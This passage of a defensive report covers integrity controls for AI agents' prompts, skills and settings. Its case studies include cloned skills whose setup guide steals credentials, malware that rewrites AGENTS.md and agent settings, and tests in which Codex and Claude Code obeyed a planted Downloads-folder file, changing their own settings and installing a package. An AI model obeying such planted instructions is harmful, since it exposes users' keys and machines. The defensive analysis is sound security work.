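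AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the break-in to a GitHub token with overly broad permissions in the build configuration. The hacker used it to commit the text, and the release process picked up the commit automatically. A syntax error kept the malicious code from running. AWS revoked the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. It published the bulletin six days after the bad release.

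The bulletin doesn't mention signatures, but a signature on the release would have been genuine, as it was for SolarWinds, because the malicious text was already in the source. Checking the version number wouldn't have helped either, since 1.84.0 was the newest version. Requiring a second person's signed approval for every commit would have stopped the release, as long as the requirement also applied to automated tokens.

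AWS published the digest of version 1.84.0 so that customers could search for it. This search finds exact copies, but it would miss the forked and derivative copies that AWS also wanted people to replace, because their digests would differ.

### Skills that changed after people had installed them

In August 2026 the security company Zenity described a campaign that used copies of real skills. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* gives this history:

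| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July 2 | An attacker creates a GitHub organisation with nearly the same name as the makers of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and clones their repository |
| July 5 | The cloned skills appear on skills.sh, a public registry, still harmless |
| July 6 | The attacker adds malicious code to the Paperclip program in the clone, but not to the skills |
| July 11 | The attacker adds a malicious setup guide to the skills, which reach eighth place on the registry's daily trending list |
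| August 2 | The registry and GitHub remove everything within 12 hours of Zenity's report |

The main instruction files described legitimate tasks. The harmful instruction, to download and run a program that stole passwords and keys, was in the setup guide, which the agent opened only when it had to install or start Paperclip. The guide also described its method as the only supported way to install Paperclip, which steered agents away from the real package.

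The registry's counter reached 1.7 million installs across the family of skills. Zenity warns that this isn't a count of people, and the number of victims is unknown. The counter showed 2,264 installs for one skill three days after the attacker created the clone, so a high count is weak evidence that anybody has looked at a skill. The Next Web's *Malicious AI 'skills' turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* points out that Zenity sells agent security and that its findings also promote its scanning service.

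By then skills.sh had added scanners from the companies Gen, Socket and Snyk, according to Trail of Bits. A scan on July 5 would have correctly passed the skills. The registry could have caught the attacker's edits to the files by comparing digests, as Ji and colleagues suggest. That check would not have worked in the AIR demonstration, where the skill itself never changed.

Users who installed a skill before July 11 and locked its digest would have kept the harmless version. The lock wouldn't have covered the Paperclip program, which the attacker had altered earlier. Signing alone wouldn't have helped people who mistook the clone for the original, but a user who checked the signature against the signer named on Paperclip's own website would have rejected the clone from the start.

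The same attacker also published two infected Python packages. Outside researchers spotted one within two hours and the other within one, whereas the skills stayed up for 22 days. Waiting a day before installing works well for packages but would not have protected users of these skills. The public source code for one of the packages was a decoy. Its release workflow downloaded and published a file that the attacker had uploaded by hand. Provenance for such a release could correctly list the public repository and workflow even though the program was not built from the code there.

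Zenity (2026) found other skills that tampered with the agent's configuration. One had the agent add a line to its own system prompt that would reinstall the skill if somebody deleted it. Another replaced a skill that comes with Claude. If the shop's harness compares its prompt and list of skills with signed versions at each load, both changes would fail the check.

### Settings that malware rewrote

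Developers rarely sign the settings and instruction files that coding agents read. A settings file can name a command to run whenever a session starts, and an instruction file such as `AGENTS.md` describes a project in plain English. NVIDIA notes that agents treat instruction files as trusted context by design, so a malicious library can influence an agent by rewriting one during a build. Google Cloud adds that such a file can be a risk even if it contains no exploit code.

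Malware related to the TanStack worm specialises in altering such files. Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) describes a version that searches a developer's home folder for the settings of many coding tools and adds a start-up command to each. It leaves the existing commands in place, so the tools still work. For tools that read written rules, it adds an instruction to run the malware without mentioning it.

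Related worms also spread through repositories. Fogel (2026) reports in *Your agents answer to Hades* that a worm with one stolen GitHub token adds such files to every repository the victim can change, and that it reached 73 of Microsoft's repositories in June. Developers who open an infected copy in certain tools run the malware without installing anything. Microsoft found the same technique in the malware that spread through keyv and more than 400 other packages. The altered settings could restart that malware after the developer had removed the package.

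Nobody had signed these files, and in many cases nobody had to approve changes to them. Some tools ask developers whether to trust a repository, but Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* found that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini's command-line tool could keep trusting a folder after its settings had changed. Mindgard recommends tying approval to the content, which requires only a digest, so that a changed file needs new approval.

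Tenable recommends that teams review changes to these files as strictly as code changes, and that the build system compare the files with saved digests before any agent runs. This works for files in a repository, because the comparison runs on a machine the malware doesn't control. It works less well for settings in a developer's home folder, because malware with the developer's permissions can edit the saved digest along with the file, or sign the new settings if the signing key is on the same machine. Keeping the key on a hardware device that requires a touch would help, provided the developer notices an unexpected request.

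Tenable also found that the attackers had wrapped part of their code in requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, which can make an AI scanner refuse to read the file. A check that treats a refusal as a clean result would pass the file.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026 Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported a malicious `AGENTS.md` in a customer's Downloads folder. The file contained an instruction to install a known malicious package, and Forever's software stopped a coding agent from installing it. Nobody knew how the file got there. Forever showed that a website can save a file to that folder without a click, but did not show that this had happened here.

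Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes the tests that followed:

| | Codex | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted file | The attacker's own, disguised as engineering guidelines | Forever's, modelled on the attacker's |
| What the agent did | Changed its own settings, then installed the package | Changed a setting so that its requests, with the user's login token, went to Forever's server |
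| How often | More than 90% of attempts | About 50% |

The Codex figure comes mostly from runs with a harmless stand-in for the package. The researchers say they ran the real package once, on an isolated machine. Claude Code normally asks a person before making such a change, so the rate among real users would also depend on how they answer. Codex follows an `AGENTS.md` in the Downloads folder only if the user has worked there before. Forever, which sells protection against this kind of attack, says about half of its customers run a coding agent in that folder.

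OpenAI and Anthropic could do more to prevent this attack, though Forever argues that they have nothing to patch because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. A harness could ignore instruction files in the Downloads folder, or ask the user to approve any instruction file with a new digest. Few people would read the attacker's whole file before approving it, however, since it was 13 kilobytes of dull guidelines. Requiring a signature from a listed signer would be stronger, but it would also block most legitimate instruction files, because most projects don't sign them.

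### An authentic update that crashed Windows

A case from outside AI shows how much harm an update can do without any attacker. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its Windows customers a file that helps its software recognise suspicious behaviour, and their machines began to crash. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the fault:

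1. The definition of the file's format listed 21 inputs, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20.
2. Earlier files accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it, and the tests made the same choice.
3. One of the new entries required a particular value for the 21st input.
4. CrowdStrike's validator passed it, because the validator also assumed 21 inputs.
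5. On customers' machines, the software read past the end of its list of 20 inputs and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike treated this file as configuration and gave it less protection than code. New versions of the software went through Microsoft's certification programme and a staged release, first to CrowdStrike's own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. The content file had a validator but no staged release, and customers couldn't delay it. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* notes that content updates didn't get the same internal tests and reviews as software.

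CrowdStrike didn't mention signatures on the content files in either of its two reports. The omission hardly matters, because the file was the latest version and came from CrowdStrike through its normal channel, so it would have passed every check in TUF.

The refund agent could fail in the same way. Suppose the finance team writes a rule that depends on the customer's country, and its validator lists country as an available field, but the harness doesn't send it. The policy would pass validation and have a valid signature, but fail on the first real claim. The shop should test a new policy in the harness that will use it, which is one of the changes CrowdStrike made.

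### Two people to approve a prompt

Many companies require a second engineer to approve code changes. The Grok case shows the weakness of enforcing that rule only in the review tool, since somebody can change the live prompt by another route. A company can enforce the rule when the server loads the file, by having the server accept a new prompt or policy only if two people on a list have signed it. The person who administers the server shouldn't be one of them.

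The second signer must also be able to judge the change. A security engineer may miss that a new sentence about "goodwill gestures" will cost the shop money, and a finance clerk may miss that a new tool permission exposes customers' addresses. For prompts and policies, one approver could come from the staff who understand the task and the other from security.

Requiring two signatures can be a problem in an emergency, such as fraud at night when only one approver is awake. The shop could accept one signature for changes that reduce what the agent may do, such as lowering the cap, and always require two for increases. A mistaken reduction would mostly delay honest customers. The server can enforce this rule for numeric settings, but it can't determine whether an edited paragraph makes the agent stricter, so every change to a prompt would need both signatures.

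### Releasing in stages and going back

In a staged release, a small share of machines or customers gets an update first, and more get it after a waiting period if nothing goes wrong. This is useful only if the first group runs the same version that everyone else will get. CrowdStrike now stages releases of its content files and lets customers choose when to receive them. After the Claude Code complaints, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and waiting periods for changes to its system prompt, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic also wants more of its staff to use the exact public version, because many had been using different builds and had missed the faults.

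A staged release reveals obvious faults sooner than subtle ones. If a new policy crashes the harness, the shop will know within minutes. A prompt that makes the agent slightly too generous is much harder to spot. Suppose the agent handles 300 claims a day and wrongly approves 1% of them, and a new prompt would raise that to 5%. If a tenth of claims go through the new prompt, that is 210 claims in a week, of which the agent would wrongly approve about 10 instead of about 2. Somebody has to recheck all 210 by hand to see the difference.

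Staging also delays urgent changes. When the shop lowers its cap to stop fraud, a staged release leaves the old cap on most claims at first. Tighter limits can therefore go to everyone at once, and looser ones in stages.

| Case | Two approvals, checked at loading | Staged release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok, May 2025 | Stops it, unless the person can switch off the check | Limits it, unless the person can skip the stages |
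| Grok, July 2025 | Stops it if the check covers the full assembled prompt | Probably limits it, because the bad answers were conspicuous |
| Amazon Q | Stops it | Little effect, because the faulty code failed quietly |
| Cloned skills | No effect if the approvers trust the clone | Limits the damage if a company tries new skills on one isolated machine |
| Altered settings files | Stops it if the signing keys are out of the malware's reach | No effect, because malware doesn't use the release process |
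| CrowdStrike | No effect | Limits the crash to the first group |

Going back to an earlier version also needs practice. CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes, but crashed machines couldn't fetch the corrected one. It took until July 29 for about 99% of its customers' Windows machines to be back online. CrowdStrike's list of improvements includes rollback tests. The shop can run such a test by giving a spare server a deliberately broken policy as version 42 and checking that it can still download and load version 43. If the broken policy stops the program that fetches updates, somebody will have to repair each server by hand. Rollback also doesn't recover money that the agent has already paid out.

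### Can anybody judge a prompt by reading it?

Two reviewers can check a line of code against what it is supposed to do, but they may understand every word of a prompt and still not know how the model will respond to it. Their signatures on the prompt could therefore provide almost no evidence that the agent will behave well.

Two incidents strongly support the objection that a reviewer may approve a harmful instruction because it looks harmless. After Grok's July failure, xAI had to experiment with removing and changing parts of the instructions to find the lines responsible. Willison (2025) quotes the three it identified. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, which a reviewer might have questioned. Another only asked it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply, which almost anybody would have approved.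 Claude Code's limit on the length of answers also looked harmless and had passed weeks of tests. Anthropic says it hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the prompt, so reading or testing the line alone could not have established that it was safe. The company withdrew it after four days.

Reviewers can sign test results as well as text. The finance team would run the refund agent on a fixed set of sample claims with the new prompt, and the test system would sign a record of the score. The record would have to include the digests of the assembled prompt, the skills, the tool descriptions and the sample claims, along with the versions of the harness and the model. As with a model's quality report, the shop's server would require a passing record for that exact combination, along with the two approvals. Anthropic has committed to testing every change to the system prompt on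 each model and, according to ice-ice-bear (2026), to introducing new tools to review and audit such changes. Signing the results would be an additional step.

A signed score is only as good as the test behind it, and small effects need large tests. InfoQ attributes Anthropic's miss partly to a set of tests too narrow to detect a 3% drop. Suppose the refund agent decides 95% of claims correctly and a new prompt lowers this to 92%. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of claims needed for each prompt is about:

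```
n = 7.84 × [0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08] / (0.95 − 0.92)^2 ≈ 1,055
```

A drop to 85% would need only about 140. Running the same claims through both prompts can reduce these numbers somewhat. The shop should also repeat a smaller test regularly, because the provider may change the commercial model while the prompt stays the same. Ordinary logs can help too. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, analysed 6,852 of her session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her claims.

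Tests can't replace reading the prompt, because an insider can write an instruction that the tests never trigger. An instruction to approve every claim from one customer would leave the test score unchanged, but anybody who read the prompt would see it at once. Even a short test would probably have caught Grok's May instruction, because it surfaced in conversations that had nothing to do with South Africa.
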